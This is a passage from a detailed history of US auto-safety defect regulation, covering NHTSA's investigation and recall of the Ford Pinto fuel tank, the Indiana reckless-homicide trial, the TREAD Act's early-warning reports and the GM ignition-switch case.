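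Even after the cut, the punitive award was nearly nine times the $400,000 in civil penalties that Ford could have faced for staying silent about the defect when the car was launched, but it came to only $2.50 for each of the 1.4 million cars recalled in 1978. The five changes would have cost $15.30 per car. Ford's total exposure was much larger, because it faced more than a hundred other suits over Pinto fires. But the damages came years after the decisions they punished, and they were for building the car rather than for staying silent about it. A court could get Ford's files only because someone had been burned, had sued and had refused to settle.

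### Did Ford ever conclude that the tank was defective?

Mother Jones accused Ford of selling a car it knew was a firetrap. The strongest support came from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had been in charge of crash testing. He testified in Grimshaw that the company's highest managers had approved production knowing that the tank could rupture at low speed and that repairs would cost very little. Other witnesses said the test results had gone up the chain of command. The court accepted that much of the evidence was circumstantial.

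In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), Schwartz reviewed the trial record and rejected much of the popular story, including the usual reading of the Grush-Saunby paper. He thought trunk space and American custom best explained where Ford had put the tank. A stronger bumper, a smooth differential housing and the two sets of steel members would together have cost about $9 a car and made it appreciably safer, but he found it plausible that Ford had rejected them because of the cost, knowing that more people would die as a result. Carmakers constantly make such choices, since almost any car could be made safer at a higher price. In his account, the remaining accusation is that Ford may have made an ordinary trade-off badly.

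The sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999) went further in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, arguing from company documents and interviews that nobody at Ford ever decided to market an unsafe car. In their account, the Pinto resulted from separate parts of the company each following their own routines, in an industry and under a regulator that did not yet treat rear-impact fires as a defect. Gioia's description of the recall office closely fits this account, as does the fact that the office first voted without the crash tests.

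The two accounts may describe different people, since Copp was talking about senior managers in 1970 and Gioia about a recall office some years later. It is quite possible that the managers knew the tank was weak and called it a matter for future standards, while the office that could have called it a defect did not know how weak it was. The record doesn't establish how much any particular executive understood, but the test results and the 1971 review make it hard to believe that nobody senior had been told.

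If Copp was right, the 1966 Act arguably imposed a duty on Ford but gave the government too little means to enforce it. The managers knew enough to conclude that the car posed an unreasonable risk, and they benefited from never writing that conclusion down. Larger penalties and a power to demand test records might have changed their minds. But to punish them for not reporting, the government would still have had to prove what they had concluded, using documents it did not know existed.

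A rule of this kind would have worked less well if Lee and Ermann's account is right. If no one at Ford ever concluded that the tank was defective, Ford broke no duty to report it, and a heavier penalty for concealing such a conclusion would have made no difference. An honest recall office could keep voting against a recall indefinitely. Schwartz's account has much the same implication, because an engineer who regards a weak tank as an acceptable compromise has decided in good faith that it is not a defect. The courts' later doctrine of constructive knowledge would have helped in either case, but only after an outsider had taken the tests and field reports to a judge.

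Ford finally filed a defect report on June 15, 1978. The form had a heading for the chronology of events behind the determination that a defect existed. NHTSA had made that determination after an investigation it opened in 1977, and Ford wrote under the heading that the events were "presumably contained in the NHTSA file". It listed none of its own crash tests there, and neither of the recall office's votes.

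## The federal investigation of the Pinto, 1974 to 1978

Most of the delay in the federal investigation of the Pinto's fuel tank came before NHTSA opened a case. The agency declined to investigate in 1974 and did not begin until August 1977, one day after a press conference in Washington. Its investigators took nine months to find a defect, and Ford announced a recall a month later.

### The petition of April 1974

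In April 1974 the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto. Lawyers had told the Center about three deaths and four serious injuries in rear-end collisions at low to moderate speeds. NHTSA found too little evidence to open a defect investigation. The Center's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires* differs slightly, reporting that the petition "languished" at the agency until 1977. Both accounts may be true, because the agency could have decided that the evidence was thin without sending a formal answer, which no law required until the 1974 amendments took effect that December.

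The agency's decision is understandable. Ford had built more than 1.3 million Pintos by the end of the 1973 model year, so three deaths came to about one for every 440,000 cars. Ford's recall office set the Pinto fires aside for a similar reason. But a petition only has to justify an inquiry, and the evidence that would have settled the matter was in Ford's crash-test files. NHTSA could not yet subpoena those files, because the 1974 amendments also gave it that power.

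According to Mother Jones, a survey that the consultant Eugene Trisko prepared for NHTSA found that Ford made 24% of the cars on American roads but 42% of those whose fuel tanks ruptured in collisions. These figures are weak evidence about the Pinto, because the survey covered every Ford model and the magazine got other statistics badly wrong, but they would still have given NHTSA a reason to look more closely.

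Ford built about 514,000 more Pintos, including station wagons, for the 1975 and 1976 model years before it added a plastic shield to the fuel tank for 1977.

### *Pinto Madness* and the second petition

*Pinto Madness*, Mark Dowie's article for Mother Jones, drew largely on Ford's own documents. Lawyers preparing cases against Ford, including the Grimshaw case, had passed documents to the Center for Auto Safety, which let Dowie use its files. Harley Copp, the former Ford executive, later told Schwartz that he had also been a major source. On August 10, 1977, Dowie and Ralph Nader presented the story to reporters in Washington, and the Center resubmitted its petition. NHTSA opened case C7-38 the next day.

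The article's best-known number was wrong. Dowie wrote that, by conservative estimates, Pinto crashes had caused 500 burn deaths among people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury, and possibly as many as 900. NHTSA later documented 27 deaths. Mother Jones also predicted that at least 70 people a year would burn to death in the older Pintos. Federal crash records show 17 such deaths between January 1975 and mid-1977, or about seven a year.

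Dowie's account of the Grush-Saunby paper was misleading as well. He correctly said that Ford had used it to lobby the government, but he also gave this kind of calculation as the reason Ford had waited eight years to improve the tank. Lee and Ermann point out that later readers relied on the second claim and ignored the first. The Center for Auto Safety repeats the second claim in its own history of the case.

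Other parts of the article were correct. Dowie described the filler pipe pulling out and the bolts piercing the tank, and NHTSA later cited both kinds of failure in its finding. He also saw that the new rear-impact standard would never force Ford to recall the older Pintos. A standard applies only to cars built after it takes effect, so only a defect finding could force a recall of the two million already on the road.

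Dowie's reporting also suggests that NHTSA's engineers already had doubts about the car. When the agency began testing 1977 models against the new standard, it started with the Pinto because it expected the car to fail, but the car passed. Tom Grubbs, an agency engineer, told him that the only noticeable change from the 1976 model was the plastic shield. NHTSA had grounds to think that the older cars might fail and that a cheap part would help, but it had no defect investigation open.

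Accounts differ on what led NHTSA to investigate. Schwartz credits a wave of complaints, which readers sent using a coupon printed in the magazine. Most of the coupons probably arrived after August 11, so they better explain why the agency kept going than why it started. The Center lists publicity over the Grimshaw award among the causes, but the jury did not make that award until February 1978.

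NHTSA was also in a stronger legal position than it had been in 1974. It could now subpoena documents, and the Wheels decision had defined what counted as a defect. Ford was fitting a remedy to new Pintos, which made it harder to argue that nothing could be done for the old ones. All of this was true by the autumn of 1976, but the agency did nothing about the older cars until the press conference.

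### How NHTSA tested the car

NHTSA assigned an engineer, Lee Strickland, to decide whether the fuel tanks of the Pinto and the Chevrolet Vega warranted a mandatory recall. No rear-impact standard applied to the 1971 to 1976 Pintos, so his group had to choose its own test, and it chose one much harsher than the test for new cars. Lee and Ermann interviewed Strickland and described how the two tests differed.

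| | Standard test for 1977 cars | Strickland's test |
|---|---|---|
| Striking object | 4,000-pound moving barrier | Large, rigid car with its nose weighted to slide under the Pinto |
| Speed | 30 mph | 35 mph |
| Fuel tank | Partly filled with a less flammable solvent | Completely filled with gasoline |
| Source of ignition | None added | Striking car's headlights switched on |

A car moving at 35 mph carries 36% more energy than the same car at 30 mph. Two 1972 Pintos burst into flames on impact. A film on the car-enthusiast website BangShift shows a 1971 Chevrolet Impala hitting a 1972 Pinto at 35 mph, and both cars catch fire within seconds. The film probably shows Strickland's test, since the speed and the Pinto's model year match.

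Strickland defended the test design as an approximation of the worst conditions on a real road. That was reasonable for a defect investigation, since real cars carry gasoline and travel with their lights on, and a driver who brakes hard before a collision pushes the nose of the car down. But the test could not show that the Pinto was unusual, because most small cars of the time would also have failed at 35 mph. When Lee and Ermann asked him about this, Strickland accepted the point but replied that a shoplifter is not excused because his friends got away with it.

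Another result is harder for Ford to dismiss. The agency crashed Pinto sedans, hatchbacks and station wagons from the 1971 to 1976 model years. According to the Center for Auto Safety, a 1976 Pinto lost all its fuel in less than a minute after an impact at 30.31 mph. The standard test used almost exactly the same speed and allowed a 1977 car to lose only about a twentieth of a gallon in the first five minutes after the crash. The comparison is inexact because the Center does not say whether a car or a barrier struck the Pinto, but the leak was so far above the limit that this uncertainty matters little.

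NHTSA concluded that the Pinto became liable to burn at closing speeds of 30 to 35 mph. In Ford's own wall test of November 1970, a Pinto had leaked at 21.5 mph, which Lee and Ermann say is roughly equivalent to one car hitting another at 35 mph. Ford's stated aim was to develop a test procedure, which may help explain why the test report recommended no action on the car. Lee and Ermann cite the report from the C7-38 file, so NHTSA had evidently obtained it. The report was already more than three years old in 1974, so an investigation opened that year could have found it.

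### Twenty-seven deaths

NHTSA collected reports, some of them from Ford, of 38 rear-end collisions in which a Pinto had leaked fuel or burned. In these crashes, 27 people died and 24 survived with burns. The separate count of 17 deaths through mid-1977 came from the agency's national database of fatal accidents, which began in 1975.

The two figures are roughly consistent. Production totals suggest that, ignoring scrapped cars, Pintos had spent about 4.2 million car-years (one car in use for one year) on the road before 1975 and about 5.7 million in the period that the database covered. At the same death rate, there would have been about 13 deaths before 1975. NHTSA knew of about 10, assuming that its 27 included the later 17, so it may have missed a few early deaths but not hundreds.

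The count does not show how many people a better tank would have saved. Some may have died from the impact, and others may have been in crashes too violent for any fuel system of the time to withstand. NHTSA did not try to separate these cases, and its report did not compare the Pinto's record with those of other cars. Its finding therefore depended heavily on the crash tests.

### The finding and the recall

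On May 8, 1978, NHTSA's deputy administrator told Ford that the agency had "initially determined" that the cars had a safety defect. The finding covered Pintos from 1971 to 1976 and the 1975 and 1976 Mercury Bobcat, a nearly identical car. It left out the station wagons, which were almost ten inches longer than the sedan. The extra length probably gave the fuel tank more protection.

Ford could still answer the finding at a public hearing on June 14. In *Analyzing the Corporate Way of Dealing with Public Safety (Ford/Firestone)*, a newspaper column from the weeks before the recall, Nader (1978) reported that the company intended to contest the finding. Doing so could have delayed a recall order for months, perhaps for more than a year. Ford instead negotiated with NHTSA and announced a recall on June 9, before the hearing. Herbert Misch, a Ford vice president, said that the company disagreed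 with the finding and was acting to "end public concern" about the cars.

A hearing would have put the crash tests back in the news four months after the Grimshaw verdict. Ford probably agreed to the recall because it expected the publicity to cost more than the repairs, even if it won the hearing.

### What Ford's defect report left out

Ford sent its defect report on June 15, four working days after the announcement. Part 573 allowed five, so Ford met the deadline if it ran from the announcement. NHTSA received the report on June 19, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' entry *Fuel:fuel tank assembly*. Ford had run its own test at 21.5 mph more than seven years before it sent the report.

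The copy that Ditlow gave NHTSA shows how little a company could put in such a report. Ford estimated that 1.4 million of the cars were still in operation and that all of them were potentially affected. It quoted the letter of May 8 instead of describing the defect in its own words, and labeled the entry "Deputy Administrator's description of defect". Only the section on the repair contained much information about what Ford itself knew.

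Ford evasively referred NHTSA to the agency's own file for the chronology, but this did answer the question. The form required the events that were the basis for the determination, and NHTSA had made the determination. The question works when a company has found a defect and is explaining how. When a regulator finds the defect, the company can answer the same question without disclosing anything it knew beforehand. Ford could leave out the crash tests, the recall office's votes, and the plastic shield that, according to Nader, Ford had begun testing in 1974.

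NHTSA probably lost little, since its file already held at least one of Ford's tests, but other readers lost more. An owner, or a lawyer for someone with burns, would have learned from the defect report that Ford and the government disagreed, but not that the tank had failed in one of Ford's own tests within months of launch. The report was also hard to find. When Ditlow sent his scan to NHTSA in 2011, he pointed out that the report was not on the agency's website.

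The summary in Auto Recalls for Consumers' *1974 FORD PINTO Recall*, which comes from NHTSA's data, reflects the dispute only in listing the recall as "influenced by" the agency's Office of Defects Investigation.

### Was the Pinto worse than other small cars?

By Schwartz's measures, the Pinto was an ordinary small car. He compared the death rates of small cars in 1975 and 1976, and WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* gives his figures as 310 for the Pinto, 313 for the Toyota Corolla, 374 for the Volkswagen Beetle and 405 for the Datsun 1200/210. WardsAuto presents these as deaths per year, but they are more likely to be deaths per million cars, because Americans owned far fewer small Datsuns than Pintos. Schwartz also found that the Pinto made up 1.9% of the cars on the road and 1.9% of fatal accidents that involved some fire.

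These overall figures are poor measures of the fuel tank's safety, however. About 4% of fatal accidents involved fire, and about 15% of those followed a rear-end collision, so rear-impact fires accounted for about 0.6% of fatal accidents. If the Pinto's design had doubled its rate of deaths in such fires, removing the fault would have reduced its overall figure from 310 to about 308, a change too small to notice. Schwartz found that the Pinto did somewhat worse than the average subcompact in rear-impact fires. He accepted that this mattered legally but rejected the description of the car as a firetrap.

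Other evidence also favored Ford. In the 1973 tests reported in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's Status Report, even a full-size Plymouth Fury leaked fuel after a Volkswagen Beetle hit it at 38.8 mph. Ford also had an internal rule that its 1973 models must survive a 20 mph rear impact from a moving barrier. Lee and Ermann write that no other manufacturer had such a rule. Unfortunately, Ford's recall office later treated the Pinto's compliance with it as a reason not to call the tank defective.

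In Lee and Ermann's view, NHTSA had its own reasons for finding a defect. The courts, the Nixon administration and the industry had made it difficult for the agency to impose rules on all carmakers, so it had turned to recalls of particular models. After August 1977 it was also under pressure from the Center for Auto Safety and the public. Lee and Ermann compare the fuel tank with a transmission fault that was also linked to 27 deaths in Pintos, and to many more in other Fords, but never became a public scandal.

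This is good evidence that publicity influenced which defects NHTSA pursued, and publicity may also have encouraged the agency to choose such a severe test. It does not show that the finding was mistaken, because the 1976 car that emptied its tank at about 30 mph would have been dangerous even if no one had written to the agency.

The advocates replied that a cheap remedy had been available for years. Nader put the cost of the plastic shield at about $1 and noted that Ford dealers were already selling it to owners of the older cars, who had to pay another $20 to $25 for installation. In 2011, when the Center was pressing NHTSA over the fuel tanks of 1993 to 2004 Jeep Grand Cherokees, Ditlow submitted the Pinto papers as a precedent to show that a car could meet Standard 301 and still need a recall.

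The advocates had the stronger legal argument, because it is harder to call a risk reasonable when a one-dollar part would reduce it. A separate failing was that NHTSA did not recall other small cars, so their owners got neither a warning nor a shield. Lee and Ermann considered most of these cars comparable to the Pinto, and the AMC Gremlin probably less safe.

### From recall to repair

Ford announced the recall before its dealers had the parts for the repair, which included the shield, a longer filler pipe, a better seal and changes to the fuel cap. Ford told dealers to give priority to the 1971 to 1974 Pintos, according to instructions in Ditlow's papers.

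| Date in 1978 | Step |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Ford announces the recall |
| August 22 | Ford notifies owners, according to the federal record |
| September 6 | Ford begins sending parts to dealers for the first group of cars |
| September 11 | First date on which owners can arrange a repair |
| Early October | Ford expects to notify owners of the 1975 and 1976 cars |

The Center for Auto Safety dates the letters to September, so August 22 may be only the day mailing began. By its count, six people died in Pintos that burned after rear impacts between the announcement and the arrival of parts. Owners waited at least 94 days for a repair that took less than an hour. Press coverage may have warned many of them, but the warning was of limited use to those who still needed to drive.

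Ford tried to find owners. It used state registration records to give each dealer a list of affected cars nearby, including cars the dealer had not sold. It told dealers to follow up the names and not to turn owners away if their cars needed other work before the new parts would fit. It listed a pack of five repair kits at $110.15, or about $22 a car. At that price, parts for 1.4 million cars would have cost about $31 million. The California court estimated that fitting a shield at the factory would have cost $2.35, though the recall kit contained more than a shield.

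The federal recall record does not give the number of cars repaired, so it cannot show how much of the danger the recall removed. The number of cars covered is also uncertain. Ford estimated 1.4 million, while the Center for Auto Safety gives 1.5 million Pintos and 30,000 Bobcats in one place and 2.2 million vehicles in another.

### The Indiana trial

On August 10, 1978, a speeding Chevrolet van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind near Elkhart, Indiana, and the Pinto burst into flames. In the car were Judy Ann Ulrich, 18, her sister Lynn Marie, 16, and their cousin Donna, 18. Lynn Marie and Donna died at once, and Judy Ann died in the hospital about eight hours later. Ford had announced the recall 62 days before the crash and, according to the federal record, notified owners 12 days after it. The Ulrich family received its notice in 1979.

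The county prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, persuaded a grand jury to indict Ford for reckless homicide. This was the first time an American company had faced criminal charges over a faulty product design. The largest possible fine was $30,000.

The indictment accused Ford of designing and building a dangerous car, but Indiana did not enact its reckless homicide law until 1977, four years after Ford built the car. According to Schwartz, the prosecution therefore had to show that Ford committed a crime after the law took effect, by recklessly failing to repair the car or warn its owners.

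The prosecution's case weakened during the trial. It depended on a low-speed collision, as Epstein explains in *Is Pinto a Criminal?*. Cosentino argued that the van had been going only 15 mph faster than the Pinto. A hospital orderly then testified that Judy Ann had told him before she died that they had stopped on the highway to pick up their gas cap. If the Pinto was standing still, the impact speed was close to the van's full speed. Ford's lawyers also showed films of similar vans damaging other cars in much the same way, and a former head of NHTSA testified for Ford that the Pinto was as safe as others in its class.

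Ford's defense had a staff of 80 and about $1 million, while Cosentino had about $20,000 and the help of volunteer law professors and students. The jury acquitted Ford on March 13, 1980. In Schwartz's reading, the jurors were ambivalent about the car but concluded that Ford had not been reckless in carrying out the recall.

Epstein thought Cosentino should never have brought the case. Civil law expects a carmaker to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent, so he argued that an honest calculation could not be a crime, even if its result was wrong. The prosecution would have had to prove that Ford's people believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. A finding by federal officials in 1978 did not prove what Ford's engineers had believed in 1973. The good-faith test in the 1966 Act similarly protected a company that stayed silent, because it also depended on what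 the company believed.

The Center for Auto Safety objected that the jurors had seen only part of the evidence. The judge admitted crash tests that favored Ford but excluded NHTSA's. He also excluded Ford's tests of Pintos built before 1973, because the design had since changed. Epstein, who agreed with the acquittal, called that ruling questionable.

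## Early-warning reports and the General Motors ignition switch

Through the 1980s and 1990s, a carmaker could still keep its injury claims and warranty records to itself unless it concluded that a vehicle had a safety defect or NHTSA demanded the files. Congress changed this in October 2000, after treads peeled off Firestone tires on Ford Explorers and similar vehicles and at least 238 people died in the United States. The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Act let NHTSA require routine early-warning reports.

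From 2003 onward, GM sent NHTSA thousands of reports under the new early-warning system about cars with the faulty ignition switch, but it did not recall the cars until February 2014.

### What Ford and Firestone knew about the tires

In 1996 Arizona officials told Firestone that the treads on its tires were separating in hot weather. Firestone's engineers inspected the tires, blamed heavy loads and rough roads, and replaced them with a tougher kind. By 1997 the company's records showed a rise in injury claims. In 1998 Ford began replacing Firestone tires in Venezuela, where 46 people had died. By the spring of 2000 limited campaigns had also taken place in the Middle East, Malaysia and Thailand, but neither company told NHTSA.

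The law did not clearly require them to, because Firestone had not concluded that its tires were defective. It blamed the failures on owners who neglected or overloaded the tires, much as GM had blamed truck owners for its broken wheels. The companies did not have to send NHTSA their claims data, and no rule covered replacement campaigns in other countries. A company could therefore replace a tire model in Venezuela and keep selling it in Texas without having to explain why.

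NHTSA did get one useful warning, from Samuel Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, who found 21 crashes in 1998 and 30 more in 1999 and sent the agency details of both groups. NHTSA did not open even a preliminary inquiry until March 2000, a month after a Houston television station reported on the tires and began directing worried callers to the agency. Injury lawyers had known about such crashes since 1996 but kept quiet because a finding of no defect could have hurt their lawsuits. By one count, there were 271 known deaths, all but 13 of them after 1996.

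Until NHTSA opened its inquiry in 2000, the companies kept their evidence to themselves, and Boyden's evidence reached the agency but had little effect. The TREAD Act mainly addressed the companies' failure to share their evidence.

### What Part 579 requires

NHTSA put the new duties into *49 CFR Part 579* in July 2002. The rule covers information that "may help identify defects". A company can count claims and complaints without deciding what caused them, so it can file a report without admitting a defect.

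The rule has three parts, all still in force when NHTSA (2025) described them. Manufacturers must send the agency copies of the bulletins they issue to dealers and owners, report recalls and similar campaigns abroad within five days of deciding to conduct them, and supply early-warning data. Under the foreign-reporting requirement, the agency would have learned about the Venezuelan tires in 1998.

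*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General prompted by the GM case, describes in detail the several forms of early-warning data.

| Type of data | What the maker sends |
|---|---|
| Claims and notices of death or injury | A report on each one, whatever part it involves |
| Property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims | The number each quarter for each listed system or condition |
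| Field reports from dealers | The number each quarter |
| Other field reports | The number, and copies of those that involve a listed system or condition |

A field report is an account of a failure that someone dealing with the vehicle in use sends to the maker, such as a GM employee whose company car stalls. Makers also report how many vehicles they built, so NHTSA can work out rates.

The full reporting duty originally applied to companies that made at least 500 vehicles a year and to makers of tires and child seats. Automotive Fleet reported that smaller carmakers and most parts makers had to submit only the reports on deaths, and that the first reporting period began on April 1, 2003. NHTSA revised the size thresholds in 2009.

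Companies report quarterly, and in 2004 NHTSA extended the deadline from 30 to 60 days after the quarter ends. A complaint received on the first day of a quarter can therefore take five months to appear in NHTSA's figures. Some NHTSA screeners told the auditors that they seldom used the data because it arrived so late.

NHTSA keeps warranty data and field reports confidential, although its staff consider field reports from outside the dealerships the most valuable kind. Death and injury reports are more open, and the Center for Auto Safety later counted GM's.

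### What GM knew about the switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related cars, a small spring-loaded plunger held the ignition key in the Run position. GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimeters to turn the key to Accessory, about the torque exerted by a 300-gram weight hung five centimeters from the center of the lock. The switch required less, so a driver's knee, or a bump in the road if the key ring was heavy, could knock the key out of position. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that fires the airbags could lose power.

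GM admitted most of the history in a statement attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) filed by the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York. The switch repeatedly fell short of the specification in the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" but approved it.

Customers, journalists and GM's own employees soon reported stalls. In November 2004 the company opened the first of six engineering inquiries over five years. Its engineers rejected a new key head that would have greatly reduced the problem for less than a dollar a car. They had decided that a stall was not a safety concern, so they judged each remedy as a business expense. The Cobalt's performance manager disagreed, because a driver who suddenly lost power steering and brakes could crash, but his colleagues overruled him. In June 2005 two GM safety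 executives drove a Cobalt and confirmed that a knee could switch it off. GM publicly acknowledged the problem but told a newspaper that it was not a safety issue.

GM had already warned its dealers in a February 2005 notice. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate the delay, wrote in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that the notice mentioned a "stall" and did not go to consumers. In December 2005, GM replaced it with a formal bulletin that left out the word, as CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reported. GM later admitted that a senior manager had kept the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. Only about 430 of more than two million owners received the key insert that the bulletin recommended.

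In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a longer plunger for new cars but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped with cars built after 2006, but they could not explain why, and the engineer denied making any relevant change. In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of a woman who had died in Georgia exposed the difference by showing the engineer X-rays of both switches.

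GM's investigators had found the main fault a year before that. In the spring of 2012 they went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical problem, noticed that a Cobalt's key turned too easily, and bought a fish-weighing scale from a bait shop to measure the force. A proper study in May confirmed the result. GM accepts that some of its staff knew from about this time that the switch was a safety defect. It told NHTSA 20 months later, although the rule required it to report a defect within five working days.

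GM spent those months looking for a remedy, enough parts and a complete explanation of which cars had the fault. These were sensible preparations for a repair but no reason to postpone the report. GM had been investigating the switch for more than 800 days when it told NHTSA, on November 7, 2013, that it took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once an issue entered its formal process.

### What GM's reports contained

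From 2003 through 2013 GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. About 90 of the reports involved at least one death. NHTSA also received 9,266 consumer complaints about the same cars. These totals cover faults of every kind, but some of the reports described the switch exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she identified the switch as the cause and wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

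NHTSA's filing system made the pattern hard to see. Automakers sort reports under 24 broad codes, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. NHTSA gave automakers no detailed guidance on which code to choose. The auditors traced how GM and NHTSA's contractors had filed reports about the same switch.

| Report | What it described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, September 2003 | A knee hit the keys of an Ion and its engine stopped, twice at 65 mph | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
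| GM field report, March 2005 | A knee hit the key holder and a Cobalt stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| GM bulletin, in NHTSA's database from February 2007 | The key could turn by accident and cut electrical power | Steering |
| GM field report, May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice shut off when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| GM death report on a Wisconsin crash | The key was in Accessory and the airbags did not open | None of the listed systems |

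NHTSA's contractors chose the codes for the 2003 complaint, and GM chose the codes for the other four reports. Even an accurate count of electrical faults would have included only one of these reports.

The most important report came from Wisconsin, where two teenagers died in a Cobalt in October 2006. A state trooper who investigated the crash found the key in the accessory position, looked up similar complaints on NHTSA's website, and suggested that the switch had disabled the airbags. GM sent his report to NHTSA in June 2007. GM had a copy, but no engineer investigating the switches recalled seeing it before 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

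### How NHTSA missed the connection

In March 2007 an early-warning analyst referred a pattern of Cobalt airbags failing to open. That September a screener, one of the staff who look for possible defects, proposed investigating the Cobalt and the Ion based on 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel of officials declined the proposal in November without recording a reason.

Staff later told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood how the airbags worked. Its members thought the airbags had failed to inflate because the drivers wore no seatbelts and the cars had left the road. An airbag investigator also argued that the two models drew complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. Ford's recall office had used the same kind of comparison to excuse the Pinto, but in both cases an ordinary overall rate could hide a specific and deadly fault.

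NHTSA already had the explanation in its files. Two employees read the trooper's report in 2007, but neither noted what he had written about the switch. One of them saw that the car's recorder had logged the power as "accessory" and concluded that a delay between impacts had kept the airbags from deploying. The agency's crash investigators also raised the switch as a possible cause in April 2007. They said they sent their report to the defects office, which told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed it.

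The auditors put much of the blame on poor training, and the evidence supports them. Three screeners who handled airbag cases had no training in airbags. But GM's engineers, who had designed the car, also took years to connect the switch to the airbags. The stalls looked like an engine or electrical nuisance and the crashes looked like airbag failures, so specialists in either subject could study their half of the evidence carefully and still miss the cause.

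NHTSA had later chances to correct the mistake. A senior official who had missed the meeting wrote that the proposal looked like one "we want to jump on", and the agency assigned the screener to watch for new cases. The screener left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2011 an internal analysis compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th in consumer complaints but fourth in fatal incidents and second in injuries. It thus stood out in the makers' death and injury reports but not in the complaints, yet NHTSA did not open an investigation.

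From 2012, GM sent most of its documents as .docx files, a format that was not on NHTSA's accepted list and that the agency's software could not read. Before the recall, agency staff reviewed one of 13 airbag-related field reports that may have involved the switch. They did not notice the problem with the others until after the recall.

Workload made such mistakes more likely. In 2014 one employee initially screened about 330 complaints a day, usually spending seconds on each, and passed on about one in ten. Officials also disagreed about how much evidence an investigation needed. NHTSA's lawyers thought the agency could force a recall by proving that a fault was severe and either frequent or traceable to a cause. The head of the screening division wanted all three before he would even propose an investigation. About 70% of investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in recalls, which suggests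 that the agency was mainly opening cases it expected to win.

Several people probably died because of the 2007 decision. The history GM admitted to includes five later crashes that killed seven people in Cobalts whose power mode was Accessory or Off. An investigation might not have traced the problem to the switch quickly, and a recall would not have reached every car. Even so, NHTSA had enough evidence in 2007 to ask GM about the switch, and GM was already fitting a stronger one.

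There is little evidence on whether early-warning data generally speed up recalls. The federal Volpe National Transportation Systems Center reviewed NHTSA's statistical tests in 2008 and could not tell whether they worked. In 2015 the auditors found that NHTSA still did not know what its results would look like if no car had a defect, so it could not separate a real pattern from chance. The GM case shows only that the data could prompt a proposal years before a recall.

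### Reports that never arrived

Some of the best evidence stayed inside GM. Part 579 covers claims, complaints and repairs, but not a manufacturer's laboratory tests or its reasons for changing a part, so GM did not have to include the failed torque tests or the new plunger in its early-warning reports. Under the same rule, Ford would have had to report the Pinto's burn injuries but could have withheld the 1970 wall crash test that showed their cause.

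Companies also withheld information that the rule did require. Honda failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims over 11 years and paid $70 million in penalties. NHTSA staff had asked the company about inconsistencies by early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until Honda itself disclosed the omission in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles sent none of its required death and injury data for about a decade, and NHTSA had known about this since 2004. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid reporting a fire.

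NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records to check the reports but had never done so. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". Its requests for the documents behind the numbers averaged 23 a year from 2006 to 2009 and four a year from 2010 to 2014.

Inspections and penalties can deal with missing reports, but they would have done little about the trooper's report, which NHTSA already had. To act on it, NHTSA needed people who understood the cars and had time to read the reports. The auditors made 17 recommendations covering both problems, and NHTSA accepted all of them. It also began bringing its crash investigators to every meeting of the panel that decides which cases to open, a simple change that might have exposed the switch defect in 2007.

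The Center for Auto Safety (2014) criticized Valukas for ignoring GM's early-warning reports, which the Center said had revealed deaths and injuries from the switch as early as 2004. The objection was fair because Valukas was giving an account of what the company knew. GM had collected and filed the reports itself, so its lawyers and engineers could have looked for the pattern without waiting for NHTSA.

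### Words to avoid

In January 2008 GM taught some of its engineers how to write about faults. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the agency's settlement with GM, reproduces the slides from that training. They list dozens of "judgment words" to avoid, including lurid ones such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also "defect", "failure", "problem" and "safety". Engineers were to write "issue, condition, matter" for a problem and "does not perform to design" for a defect.

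Part of the advice was good. One slide recommended writing that wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit, rather than that a car was dangerous, and the specific description is more useful to an engineer. But the duty to recall depends on a judgment that a defect relates to safety. Staff who avoid writing "defect" or "safety" are less likely to record that judgment, and their colleagues are less likely to act on it. The training came after the decisions GM made about the switch from 2004 to 2007, so the slides cannot explain them. They do show that the earlier removal of "stall" fitted a wider concern about how internal documents would look to outsiders.

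In *GM to engineers*, a GM spokesman told Fox Business that the culture had changed and that the company now encouraged employees to discuss safety. The settlement required GM to reject its earlier advice to engineers in its training. It also barred GM from delaying a recall decision because it had not yet found the exact cause or a remedy. For a year, GM had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering. This requirement went further than the defect report or Part 579 because NHTSA could learn of a suspicion before anyone at GM had confirmed it.

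### Penalties and the number of deaths

GM paid a $35 million civil penalty for reporting the defect late. This was the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations, and it came to about $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars recalled in the United States. In September 2015, GM also agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a criminal case, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charges for three years.

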